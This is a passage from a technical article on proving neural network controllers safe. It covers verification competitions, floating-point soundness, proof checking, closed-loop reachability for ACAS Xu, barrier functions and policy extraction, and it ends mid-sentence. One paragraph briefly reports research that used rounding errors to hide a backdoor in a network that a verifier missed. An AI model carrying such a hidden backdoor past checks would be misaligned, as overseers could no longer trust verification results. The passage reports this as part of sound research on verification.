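The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The image generators include the largest networks in the table, but they have only five inputs, and the benchmark restricts those to small ranges. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 pieces, whereas halving each of 3,072 gives $2^{3072}$, so verifiers working on images mostly split on ReLUs instead. The CIFAR-100 figure understates what the tools can do because its benchmark leaves out images that a simpler bounding method could handle (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

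More time does not always help. For another benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, and about one in seven questions about the hardest network remained unresolved.

The regions in image benchmarks are also very small. The usual claim is that a classifier's label for one picture stays the same when every pixel changes slightly. This avoids having to define a pedestrian in pixels, but it doesn't cover other pictures, and it is useful only if the original label was right. One robotics benchmark, MetaRoom, includes camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof for that region is valid, but a moving robot would leave the region almost at once.

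The competition's largest network, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters. One benchmark tests vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, but its two networks have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Some of the image generators are larger transformers, but they have only five inputs. These results give little reason to expect proofs about language models with billions of parameters. They are much more encouraging for controllers with a few numerical inputs. Marzari and colleagues compared tools on small policies for tasks such as balancing a pole and landing a simulated spacecraft, and found that bound propagation scaled better than exact solvers as the number of questions grew.

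### Mapping all the unsafe inputs

A verifier that refutes a property usually returns one counterexample, but an engineer who wants to repair the policy would rather know every input on which it fails.

Suppose the lead in the small example were $0.75 - |x_1 - x_2|$. A yes-or-no verifier might return the input (1, 0), where the lead is −0.25. The full answer is the two triangles in opposite corners of the square where $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ by at least 0.75. They cover 6.25 per cent of the square.

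For larger networks the unsafe set can break into a huge number of pieces. Computing it exactly is #P-hard, which means that it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic puzzle instead of finding one. Approximate methods are much faster. Marzari and colleagues report these figures, taken from an earlier paper, for VCAS, a benchmark based on a vertical collision-avoidance system for aircraft:

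| Method | Share of the unsafe set found | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| ε-ProVe | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |

PREMAP found 90.8 per cent of the unsafe inputs about 500 times faster than the exact method. An engineer can use this partial set to look for places to collect more training data. But anyone who used it to decide when to switch the policy off would leave the policy on for the other 9.2 per cent of unsafe inputs.

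That use needs an over-approximation of the unsafe set. In the small example, a square with sides of 0.25 around each triangle would together contain every unsafe input. The two squares cover 12.5 per cent of the region, twice as much as necessary, so the policy would sometimes switch off on safe inputs. Some methods compute such outer bounds, but Marzari and colleagues note that they still struggle with large policies.

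Even approximate maps take a long time to compute on harder tasks. On Dubin's rejoin, another of the survey's benchmarks, PREMAP took 656 seconds to find 78.7 per cent of the unsafe set.

### When the computer rounds its numbers

The proofs so far ignore rounding. Computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a limited number of digits. The result can therefore depend on the order of the operations, as *No Soundness in the Real World* explains.

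Suppose a policy computes the safe action's lead over the forbidden one as $1 + A - A - 0.5$, where $A$ is 16,777,216. The exact answer is 0.5, so the policy should pick the safe action. But in ordinary single precision, $1 + A$ rounds to $A$, so a computer that works from left to right gets −0.5 and picks the forbidden action. Another computer that subtracts $A$ from $A$ first gets 0.5, so the same network can be safe on one machine and unsafe on another, even with the same input.

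Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point errors matter in practice. Given a trained network, they could efficiently search for inputs that disproved a complete verifier's claims. They also built networks that led an incomplete verifier to wrong results. A year later, Zombori and colleagues, in *Fooling a complete neural network verifier*, used rounding errors to hide a backdoor in a network, which the verifier missed completely.

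Rounding also affected scores in VNN-COMP. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They scored the results twice, first accepting only counterexamples that worked exactly on their own machine and then allowing an error of one millionth. They accepted more counterexamples the second time, so some "proved" answers were now counted as wrong. The number of wrong answers rose from 0 to 19 for the tool NNV and from 2 to 20 for CORA.

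Those proofs may still have been correct. Ladner and colleagues point out that a tolerance relaxes the property being checked, so one tool can correctly prove the original property while another correctly refutes the relaxed one. In 2026 the organisers therefore stopped treating counterexamples that needed a tolerance as evidence against another tool's proof.

One way to handle the rounding problem is to prove a safety margin. In the first example, the lead is at least 0.5 and rounding errors with such small numbers are less than a millionth, so the proof still holds. But this works only with a reliable limit on the rounding error. In the example with the large number $A$, the error was 1, twice the margin.

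A verifier can compute such a limit by widening its bounds at every step to include the worst possible rounding. PyRAT's developers say that the tool, which came third in both years, has bounds that are sound in floating-point arithmetic and is complete for ReLU networks, given enough time. Their 2026 description limits the floating-point claim to ordinary processors, although they chose a machine with a graphics processor for that year's competition. Even when the bounds are sound in floating-point arithmetic, the proof has to allow for the order in which the deployed machine adds its numbers.

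### Proofs that another program can check

Verifiers can also contain ordinary programming errors. In 2026 the organisers counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. (Not all of these were false proofs. A newcomer, Agate, had 955, largely because of a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples.)

A verifier with no recorded errors may still have produced false proofs. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It settled 3,108 questions without a recorded error. But the correct answer to most questions is unknown, and a false proof is usually discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample. The α,β-CROWN team created a benchmark with hidden counterexamples to catch such errors, but it can test only for the kinds of mistake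 its designers thought of.

According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), verifiers are so large and complex that proving them correct would be close to infeasible. The alternative is to have the verifier produce a proof that a much simpler program can check. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that a claim of safety needs a longer argument, because it has to show that no input is a counterexample.

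For the small example, the proof would be a tree with two branches:

- If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $a = x_1 - x_2$ and $b = 0$. Since $x_1 \le 1$ and $x_2 \ge 0$, the sum $a + b$ is at most 1, but a counterexample needs at least 1.5.
- If $x_2 \ge x_1$, the same argument works with the inputs exchanged.

The checker confirms that the branches cover every case and that the inequalities at the end of each branch contradict each other. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the split. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes a checker that goes through such a tree of branches and only has to combine linear expressions, without division. If a rounding error has made part of the proof invalid, the check fails at that branch and the user gets a warning. A slower solver with more reliable arithmetic can then try to repair the branch.

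The checker must also be trustworthy. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) presents early work on a checker that uses exact arithmetic and is simple enough to verify formally. By 2025 this line of work had produced the first certified checker for neural network proofs. The proofs can be very large, but *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports a method that shortened them by 37 to 82 per cent on average and cut checking time by 30 to 88 per cent.

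Proof checking does not remove the rounding problem on the deployed machine, and it is far from standard practice. *Proof Minimization* reports only a handful of attempts to make verifiers produce proofs, and the VNN-COMP organisers still call requiring proofs for safety claims a "longer term goal".

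## Can a learned policy be proved safe over a whole run?

A policy can satisfy a proved property at every decision and still reach an unsafe state. Suppose a system's state is a number $x$, which is unsafe when $|x| > 1$, and the next state is $x + u$, where $u$ is the policy's output. Suppose also that a verifier has proved that $|u| \le 0.4$ whenever $|x| \le 1$. A policy that always outputs 0.4 satisfies this limit, but it takes the system from 0 to 0.4, 0.8 and then 1.2, which is unsafe.

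The limit on $u$ leaves out the dynamics, the rule that gives the next state from the current state and action. A proof about the whole run has to cover both the limit and the dynamics. Marzari and colleagues note that even a policy that resists small disturbances at every step can become unsafe over a long run because errors compound.

### ACAS Xu in the closed loop

The standard ACAS Xu properties concern single advisories, but the system is meant to keep two aircraft apart. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the networks do this.

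The assumptions favour the networks. The other aircraft, the intruder, flies straight at a constant speed. The aircraft guided by the networks also keeps a constant speed, has perfect sensors, and follows every advisory exactly and immediately by turning at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. A run starts with the two aircraft more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart and fails if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

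Bak and Tran first changed the system slightly by rounding the state to a grid before passing it to the networks. Each network then has only finitely many possible inputs, so running it on them replaces any analysis of its layers. They then worked backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide the collision states into small pieces. The first attempt used 1,267,200 of them, covering every combination of position, heading, speeds and previous advisory.
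2. For each piece, calculate the exact set of states from which a given advisory leads into it one second later.
3. Run the networks on the grid points in that set, and discard the points where they give a different advisory.
4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, no run ends in that piece. If the search gets back to a state more than 60,760 feet out, it has found a run from a permitted start to a collision.

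The search usually found such a run in under a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the runs on the original networks, without rounding, and the replays also ended in collisions.

In one run, a fast intruder approaches the aircraft. The networks advise a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. In a second, more worrying run, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path and the networks turn it back. In a third, which lasts 159 seconds, the measured angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees a few seconds before the collision. Both values mean the same direction, but the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right one. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision.

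Random simulation rarely produced collisions and missed some that the backward search found. In level flight, 1.5 million simulated encounters contained about 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft started at different heights, the average fell to 0.07, or about one collision in 21 million encounters. In 150 million encounters of this second kind, no collision occurred with the networks' own aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

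Bak and Tran did prove a narrower claim, that the system with rounded inputs is safe when the aircraft using the networks flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It does not apply to the original networks, which receive unrounded inputs, but a manufacturer could build the rounding into the product. The networks would then behave like a large lookup table, though they were meant to replace one.

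The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on at top speed cover a combined 2,400 feet in that time, more than twice the width of the collision zone, so they could enter and leave it between checks. Bak and Tran say that standard methods for enlarging the sets could close this gap.

Because the assumptions were favourable, the failures are stronger evidence than the proof. A real system must handle an intruder that flies straight, and neither bad sensors nor slow pilots can explain these collisions. A proof under the same assumptions would not cover an intruder that turns. However, the networks were an early prototype, so the results do not show that any system in service is unsafe.

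### Pushing a set of states forward

Reachability analysis usually works forwards. It starts with the set of all permitted starting states and repeats three steps:

1. Bound the policy's outputs over the current set, using the methods for single decisions.
2. Combine the set and those bounds with the dynamics to get a new set that contains every possible next state.
3. Check whether the new set overlaps the bad states.

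If no over-approximated set of reachable states overlaps the unsafe states before the time limit, the policy is safe for that long. If one does, the check may be inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only states that no real run reaches.

The sets can grow even when the real system is settling. Suppose the next state is $x + u$ and the policy outputs $u = -0.5x$, so that $x$ halves at every step. A tool that tracks only ranges starts with $x$ between −1 and 1 and computes a range for $u$ of −0.5 to 0.5. Adding the ranges puts the next state between −1.5 and 1.5. After another step the computed range is −2.25 to 2.25, although the real state is between −0.25 and 0.25.

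As with single decisions, the bounds are loose because the tool treats $x$ and $u$ separately. Splitting the starting range into four equal pieces stops the bounds from growing, and tracking how $u$ depends on $x$ gives the exact answer.

Real tools do this with polynomials. A Taylor model, for example, is a polynomial in the starting state plus a range that contains the remaining error. This range still tends to grow with each step, and each new decision by the network adds to it. Marzari and colleagues describe the same problem in tools that use linear bounds, where the results get looser over longer time spans.

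### What current tools can prove

The most useful comparison comes from ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify closed loops. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 benchmarks, all run on the same hardware. The table shows how long three of the tools each took to find a proof. "Open" means the tool reached no answer, and a dash means its developers reported no result.

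| Task | Numbers in the state | Time span | Decisions | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | 6 | 5 s | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Steering a simple car to a target | 4 | 10 s | 50 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 1 s | 20 | open | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor reaching a height | 12 | 5 s | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | open |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 10 s | 500 | 227 s (smaller start set) | open | – |
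| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | 40 | open | – | open |

The difficulty depends on more than the number of quantities in the state. CORA succeeded on the quadrotor, which has twelve, in about half a minute. The pole on a cart has only four, but its controller makes 50 decisions a second, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this frequency makes the bounds too loose for most tools. CORA succeeded on it only after shrinking every starting range to 40 per cent of its original width.

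When bounds are too loose, the usual response is to shrink or split the starting set. CROWN-Reach split the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 pieces and took nearly an hour. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor safe only from a starting set 100 times narrower in each of six quantities. The docking spacecraft's permitted speed depends on its distance from the target. Its simulated runs look stable, but the set CORA computes "explodes over time". JuliaReach found a proof after halving the range of starting speeds.

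The networks in these benchmarks are small, with at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. Tools that check single decisions can handle much larger networks. Progress has been slow, since the tools settled essentially the same questions in 2026 as in 2025. The main improvement was in speed, with JuliaReach cutting its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

The proof for the car-following benchmark is much narrower than a certificate for a whole trip. It shows that during the first five seconds of braking, the gap between the cars stays above 10 m plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds. The proof applies only when the gap starts between 79 and 100 m, each car's starting speed varies by no more than 0.2 m/s, and the car in front brakes in one fixed way.

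In two other benchmarks, the answer depends on how the system is modeled. Three tools proved that a single pendulum's controller meets its specification when it updates its output 20 times a second. The fourth tool, immrax, which models the controller as reacting continuously, found a run that fails. In the other benchmark, aircraft avoid each other by climbing or descending. One starting climb rate is safe if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, but unsafe if the pilot always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer together.

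### Grouping states by simple conditions

Many planning problems have states made of whole numbers and only a few possible actions. For these problems, *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) introduced policy predicate abstraction, which groups together states that satisfy exactly the same predicates. Predicates are simple conditions such as $x \ge 6$ or $x \le y$.

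The method links one group of states to another if the policy's action in at least one state of the first can lead to a state in the second. This is an over-approximation because a path through the groups may enter a group at one state and leave it from another. The policy is safe if no path leads from a starting group to a failure group. Any such path may be spurious, meaning that no real run follows it.

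In a simple example, a cart moves along positions 0 to 10, starting at 0 and failing at 9 or 10. Each step takes it three positions forward or back. A trained policy moves it forward at positions 0 through 5 and back at 6 and 8. The policy also moves it forward at 7, which is a mistake because it takes the cart to 10. The actual run is 0, 3, 6, 3, 6 and so on, so the cart never reaches 7.

| Round | Groups of positions | Path to failure | Why the path is spurious | Next split |
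|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–8, 9–10 | forward | It takes the cart from 0 to 3 | between 5 and 6 |
| 2 | 0–5, 6–8, 9–10 | forward twice | It takes the cart from 0 to 6 | between 2 and 3 |
| 3 | 0–2, 3–5, 6–8, 9–10 | forward three times | The policy goes back at 6 | between 6 and 7, 3 and 4, 0 and 1 |
| 4 | 0, 1–2, 3, 4–5, 6, 7–8, 9–10 | none | | |

In the first two rounds, the dynamics alone rule out the path. The method computes which earlier positions would have led to failure and splits the groups there. For example, one forward move reaches position 9 or beyond only if it starts at 6 or beyond, so the method splits the groups between 5 and 6.

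In the third round, three moves forward really would take the cart from 0 to 9, but the path is spurious because the policy does not move the cart forward at 6, although it would at 7. The method therefore separates 6 from 7. It also traces this split back through the earlier moves, since a cart at 4 would reach 7 after one move and a cart at 1 after two. In the fourth round, the cart can enter only groups 0, 3 and 6, so the policy is safe despite its mistake at 7.

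Checking each link involves only one decision by the network. Bounded model checking, an older approach, checks a whole sequence of decisions at once and needs a separate copy of the network for each step, so the computation quickly becomes impractical. Policy predicate abstraction needs groups small enough to keep each check manageable but large enough that there aren't too many groups.

In the 2022 version, researchers had to choose the conditions by hand. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) criticised this and noted that the method also needs full access to the network and a formal model of the task. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann then automated the choice in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2023), using the kind of refinement shown in the table.

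The policy predicate abstraction program tests only one possible real run for each path, so it can miss a genuine failure in a given round. It still reaches the right answer eventually, because there are finitely many states and it distinguishes more of them each round. nuXmv, an established model checker, was sometimes better at finding unsafe runs, but of the two, only policy predicate abstraction proved any policy safe.

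In *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning*, Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues (2026) used the method on tasks whose state spaces ranged from at least $10^4$ to at least $10^{45}$ states. Listing every state would be impossible in the larger tasks. However, most checks of ordinary neural networks ran out of time after 24 hours.

### Invariants

Both methods so far explore where the policy can lead. An invariant, which is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves, makes this unnecessary. Write $F(x)$ for the state that follows $x$ when the policy chooses the action. A set $S$ proves the policy safe for all time if it meets three conditions:

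- $S$ contains every starting state.
- $S$ contains no bad state.
- Whenever $x$ is in $S$, so is $F(x)$.

The run starts in $S$, and each step keeps it there, so it never reaches a bad state. The third condition concerns only one step, so a verifier for single decisions can help prove it.

Suppose the next state is

$$F(x) = 0.5x + u$$

where $u$ is the policy's output and $x$ beyond 1 in size is again unsafe. As before, the verifier has proved that $u$ is at most 0.4 in size whenever $x$ is at most 1 in size. For any such $x$,

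$$|F(x)| \le 0.5 \times 1 + 0.4 = 0.9$$

The next state is therefore safe, and the same calculation applies to every later state. The interval from −1 to 1 is an invariant, so the policy is safe forever from any starting state in it. The same limit on $u$ was not enough when the next state was $x + u$.

The result also holds under some disturbances. If wind shifts the state by at most 0.1 in either direction at each step, the next state is still at most 1 in size.

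If the verifier could prove only that $u$ is at most 0.6 in size, the calculation would give 1.1 and the proof would fail, but the policy could still be safe. For example, a policy that outputs $u = -0.6x$ gives a next state of $-0.1x$, so the state shrinks to a tenth of its size at each step. To prove such a policy safe, the verifier would have to track how $u$ depends on $x$, as in reachability analysis.

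A forward search can sometimes find an invariant by itself. In the example, every state reachable in one step lies between −0.9 and 0.9, inside the set where the search started. Later steps therefore can't leave the starting set, so a proof about one step also covers every later step.

### Barrier functions

The set of all states that are not bad is often not an invariant. In the simplified version of Jain and colleagues' truck problem, a truck moving at speed 4 with five positions left has not passed the end of its line, but it needs six positions to stop, so an invariant has to exclude such states.

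A barrier function describes the invariant with a number $h(x)$, which must satisfy three conditions in discrete time:

- $h(x) \ge 0$ at every starting state.
- $h(x) < 0$ at every bad state.
- If $h(x) \ge 0$, then $h(F(x)) \ge 0$.

A common stricter form of the last condition is

$$h(F(x)) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x)$$

for some $\gamma$ greater than 0 and at most 1. This limits how quickly the system may use up its safety margin. In the example with $0.5x + u$, we can take $h(x) = 1 - |x|$. The next value of $h$ is then at least $0.5h(x) + 0.1$, so the condition holds with $\gamma = 0.5$.

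For the truck, let $d$ be the number of positions left and $v$ the speed. The truck needs $v(v-1)/2$ positions to stop, so a suitable function is

$$h = d - \frac{v(v-1)}{2}$$

Braking leaves $h$ unchanged, keeping the same speed lowers it by $v$, and accelerating lowers it by $2v + 1$. In the failed run described earlier, the two accelerations took $h$ from 15 to 8 and then to −1. The second acceleration was the fault, and $h$ became negative at that step.

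Proving a policy safe now requires checking two claims about its individual decisions in states where $h$ is at least 0. The policy must never accelerate when $h$ is below $2v + 1$, and it must never keep a moving truck at the same speed when $h$ is below $v$. At each fixed speed, these claims cover a range of positions, and neural network verifiers can handle claims of that form.

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of invariant set. A set is control invariant if some choice of actions keeps the system inside it, and forward invariant if the policy in use keeps the system inside it. The set of truck states with $h \ge 0$ is control invariant because the truck can always brake. It is forward invariant only for policies that pass the two checks, so finding a good barrier function does not by itself certify the policy.

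The condition can be simpler in continuous time, because a system that moves smoothly cannot leave a set without crossing its boundary. Under suitable assumptions, it is enough to show that the motion at each boundary point does not lead outwards, which is the idea behind Nagumo's theorem. A system that moves in steps can jump over the boundary, so the discrete-time condition has to hold throughout the set.

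### Learned certificates

Finding a barrier function was easy for the truck because its stopping distance has a simple formula. For a system with few dimensions and known equations, Wang and colleagues recommend numerical methods that approximate the largest possible safe set. One of their examples is a car on a race track, described by two position coordinates, heading, speed and turning rate. A grid with 100 values for each of these five numbers has ten billion points. A quadrotor is described by twelve numbers, so a grid with the same spacing would have $10^{24}$ points.

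For systems with many dimensions, researchers often train a neural network to act as the barrier function. The training program samples states and adjusts the network wherever it breaks one of the three conditions. The result is a heuristic until someone proves that the conditions also hold between the samples.

In the truck example, suppose the training data includes only speeds up to 4, and training produces the function $d - 3v$. Braking never lowers this function at those speeds, so a policy that brakes whenever the value is low passes every test on the data. At speed 8 with 24 positions left, the function is 0, so the state counts as safe. But the truck needs 28 positions to stop, so it will pass the end whatever the policy does.

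A verifier can catch this by searching for a state where the function is at least 0 but becomes negative after one step. At speed 5 with 15 positions left, the function is 0, and even braking lowers it to −1. The developer can add this state to the training data, train again and repeat the check. If the verifier eventually proves that no such state exists, the learned function is as good a certificate as one written by hand.

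To check a neural barrier function, the verifier has to follow the state through the policy, the dynamics and the barrier function, which is a longer calculation than the policy alone. Marzari and colleagues conclude that learned certificates "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden". But the verifier only has to analyse one step, so its bounds do not loosen as the time span grows.

Lyapunov functions do a similar job for progress towards a target. A Lyapunov function $V$ is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step:

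$$V(F(x)) < V(x) \quad \text{whenever } x \text{ is not the target}$$

With an extra condition, such as $V$ shrinking by at least a fixed fraction at each step, the system approaches the target. A Lyapunov function also provides invariants, because if $V$ starts below some level, it stays below that level for the whole run.

In the example with $0.5x + u$, the limit on $u$ guarantees safety but not this kind of progress. If a policy always outputs 0.4, the state settles at 0.8 instead of zero. The policy $u = -0.2x$ obeys the same limit and makes the next state $0.3x$, so $V(x) = |x|$ falls by 70 per cent at each step and the state approaches zero.

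### When chance affects the next state

An ordinary barrier function must hold for every outcome the model allows. If a rare gust could push the system out of any reasonable set, no such function exists, even if the risk is small. A supermartingale, a function whose average value does not rise from one step to the next, can establish an upper bound on the probability of failure.

Let $B$ be a function that is never negative and is at least 1 in every bad state. In every other state, the average of its next value must be no higher than its present value:

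$$\mathbb{E}[B(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t] \le B(x_t)$$

The probability of ever reaching a bad state from $x_0$ is then at most $B(x_0)$.

For example, suppose a policy makes $x$ either halve or grow by half at each step, with equal probability. The average size of $x$ stays the same, so $B(x) = |x|$ meets the condition. If $x$ starts at 0.01, the chance that it ever reaches 1 is therefore at most 1 per cent. To see why, suppose each run stops when $x$ reaches 1. Those runs end with a size of at least 1, so if they made up more than 1 per cent of all runs, the average would exceed its starting value of 0.01.

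Disturbances that never die away usually allow only a limit for a fixed time. If the average of $B$ can rise by at most $c$ per step, the chance of failure within $N$ steps is at most

$$B(x_0) + cN$$

Suppose the next state is $0.5x + u$ plus a random gust, and a verifier has shown that $0.5x + u$ is never larger in size than $x$. The gusts are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. With $B(x) = x^2$, the average of $B$ rises by at most 0.0001 per step. From $x = 0.1$, the chance of reaching 1 is at most 2 per cent over 100 steps and 11 per cent over 1,000. At 9,900 steps the bound reaches 100 per cent and is useless, although the real risk may still be tiny.

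A neural network can also learn $B$, and the result again needs verification. This is harder than for an ordinary barrier function because the verifier has to bound the average of $B$ over many possible next states. One way is to divide the possible disturbances into small ranges, take the highest value of $B$ in each, weight it by the probability of that range, and add the results. The total is at least as high as the true average, so the method is sound if the probabilities are right.

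*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends policy predicate abstraction to decide whether a policy's chance of failure stays below a chosen limit. Refinement becomes much more complicated because a counterexample is no longer a single path. In experiments, the method found useful bounds where existing probabilistic model checkers were ineffective.

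### When the dynamics are only estimated

All these proofs need a rule for the next state, and for a physical system engineers often have to estimate that rule from measurements. A proof can still hold despite errors in the estimate if it has enough margin. In the example, the next state is at most 0.9 in size and the limit is 1, so the proof holds as long as the true next state differs from the predicted one by no more than 0.1. If the true multiplier were 0.55 instead of 0.5, the bound on the next state would rise to 0.95, which is still within the limit, but a multiplier of 0.65 would raise it to 1.05 and the proof would fail.

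The effect of such errors over time depends on the system. If the state halves at each step, the effect of earlier errors halves too, so errors of at most $\delta$ per step never add up to more than $2\delta$. If the next state is $x + u$ and the policy does not correct for the errors, they can add up to $1{,}000\delta$ over 1,000 steps. A forward search over a long time span can then end with "don't know" even when the estimate is quite accurate.

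The error bound also has to hold throughout the invariant, not only at the measured points. Suppose engineers compare the predicted and actual next states at values of $x$ spaced 0.1 apart and never find an error above 0.02. If the error cannot change by more than $x$ does, it is at most 0.07 between the measurements, which is within the margin. But this limit on how fast the error changes is another assumption, and these measurements alone cannot prove it.

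Statistical estimates also weaken the claim. If a procedure gives a correct error limit 95 per cent of the time, we can have only 95 per cent confidence that "this policy is safe for all time". The doubt does not grow with each step, because the same estimate applies throughout the run. But if the estimate is wrong, every machine that relies on it may have the same fault.

Sometimes engineers can operate a system or run its simulator but have no equations for it. Wang and colleagues suggest using reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and error, to produce a safety function in such cases. Without a model of the dynamics, a verifier can't connect the policy's action to the next value of that function. Engineers can test the one-step condition on individual states, but they can't prove that it holds for the states they haven't tested.

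## Can the policy be changed so that a proof succeeds?

When a verifier finds a failure or runs out of time, the developer can change the policy and try again. Researchers have copied networks into forms that are easier to analyse, repaired the decisions that blocked a proof, and trained policies to suit the verifier. Each method produces a new policy, and any proof covers only the new policy.

### Copying a network into a decision tree

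A decision tree picks an action by asking yes-or-no questions about the state. For the car-following task, a small tree might brake if the gap is under 20 m and the car is closing at more than 10 m/s. If every question compares one state variable with a threshold, each path through the tree covers a box of states that all get the same action. A verifier can split the reachable states along the edges of these boxes and apply a known action to each piece, so it doesn't have to bound the outputs of a network.

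Good trees are hard to train by trial and error. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore copied them from trained networks. Their method, VIPER, repeats three steps:

1. Run the latest tree (or the network itself in the first round) and record the states it visits.
2. Look up the network's action in each of those states.
3. Train a new tree on all the examples collected so far.

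The tree's mistakes can lead to states that the network would never visit, which is why VIPER collects examples from the tree's own runs. It also weights each state by how much a wrong action there could cost:

$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the total reward the network would earn from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the total if it took action $a$ first and then continued as usual. In the truck problem, a truck at speed 2 with 100 positions left can safely take any action, so the weight is small. At speed 5 with 10 positions left, only braking avoids a failure, so the weight is large. The trees were about a tenth the size of those from an earlier method without these weights.

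Bastani and colleagues proved that one decision tree never loses a toy version of Pong, in which a paddle must stop a bouncing ball from falling out of the bottom of the screen. They showed that a ball starting in the top half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, so the same argument applies again each time it returns. The verifier had first found a case in which the tree misses the ball, and they fixed this by making the paddle slightly longer, which made the game easier rather than improving the policy.

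They also proved that a tree balancing a pole on a cart keeps it up for ten steps, using a linear approximation of the physics. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, show that a ten-step proof does not rule out later failures. They extracted 21 new trees with VIPER and could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. They found real failures in 20 of them. One tree with a nearly perfect average score passed the ten-step check but failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states.

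*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that VIPER works only when the policy chooses from a fixed list of actions, and that its trees can grow too large for people to follow. A proof doesn't require a readable tree, but a larger tree can also slow the verifier by splitting the reachable states into more pieces.

### Copying a network into logical formulas

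Putrich and colleagues tried a different kind of copy, called a formula neural network. Its first layer turns the state into true-or-false conditions, such as $x = 3$ or $y \le 5$. Each hidden unit joins some of these conditions into a formula with "and" or "or". The last layer scores each action by adding the weights of the formulas that are true, and the policy picks the available action with the highest score. In the truck problem, for example, the formula "speed at least 5 and at most ten positions left" could add a large weight to the score for braking.

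They copied neural networks for 26 planning tasks, training some copies to match the network's chosen action and others to match its scores for all the actions. They then gave the verifier 24 hours for each policy. The table shows the results for copies whose conditions came from the rules of the task:

| Policies | Average share of runs reaching the goal | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | No answer |
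|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original networks | 83% | 4 | 1 | 21 |
| Copies trained on actions | 82% | 1 | 11 | 14 |
| Copies trained on scores | 57% | 4 | 12 | 10 |

Verification finished for 5 of the original networks, 12 of the action-trained copies and 16 of the score-trained ones. Two of the safety proofs were also much faster for the score-trained copies than for the original networks, dropping from 1,523 seconds to 35 and from 22,528 seconds (more than six hours) to 43.

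However, most of the additional answers were "unsafe", and the number of policies proved safe did not rise. The comparison also favours the copies, because Putrich and colleagues trained several for each task and picked the one with the best verdict.

Faster verification could have proved at most three more of the original networks safe. The researchers sampled runs of the 21 networks that the verifier had left undecided and found that 18 were unsafe. The verifier had already shown one other to be unsafe, so at least 19 of the 26 networks were unsafe.

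Copying the scores probably helped with safety because the copy also learns how bad the rejected actions are, not just which action is best. But formula networks often reproduced the scores poorly. Even when Putrich and colleagues picked the score-trained copies that reached the goal most often, the success rate on one task was 70 percentage points below the original network's, a drop that a safety proof alone does not rule out.

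The choice of conditions also mattered. With a separate condition for every possible value of every variable, formulas in the score-trained copies contained 65 conditions on average, and 21 policies got no answer. Taking the conditions from the task's rules reduced the average to 8 conditions and the number of policies without an answer to 10.

A proof about a copy does not apply to the original network. In a transport task, the verifier proved a score-trained copy safe although the original was unsafe. Extending the proof to the original would require showing that both policies choose the same action in every state the copy can reach, which again requires verifying the original network. A developer who wants to rely on the proof therefore has to deploy the copy.

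### Repairing the decisions that block a proof

Repair keeps most of the policy and changes only some of its decisions. Blocking the last action before a crash is often too late, as the truck example showed. Retraining can correct earlier decisions but may introduce faults elsewhere.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, describe a method called ReachECO that uses a failed reachability proof to find out which decisions to change. It works backwards from the failure, looking for the latest point at which different actions would have avoided it. For the truck's failed run, the search would go like this:

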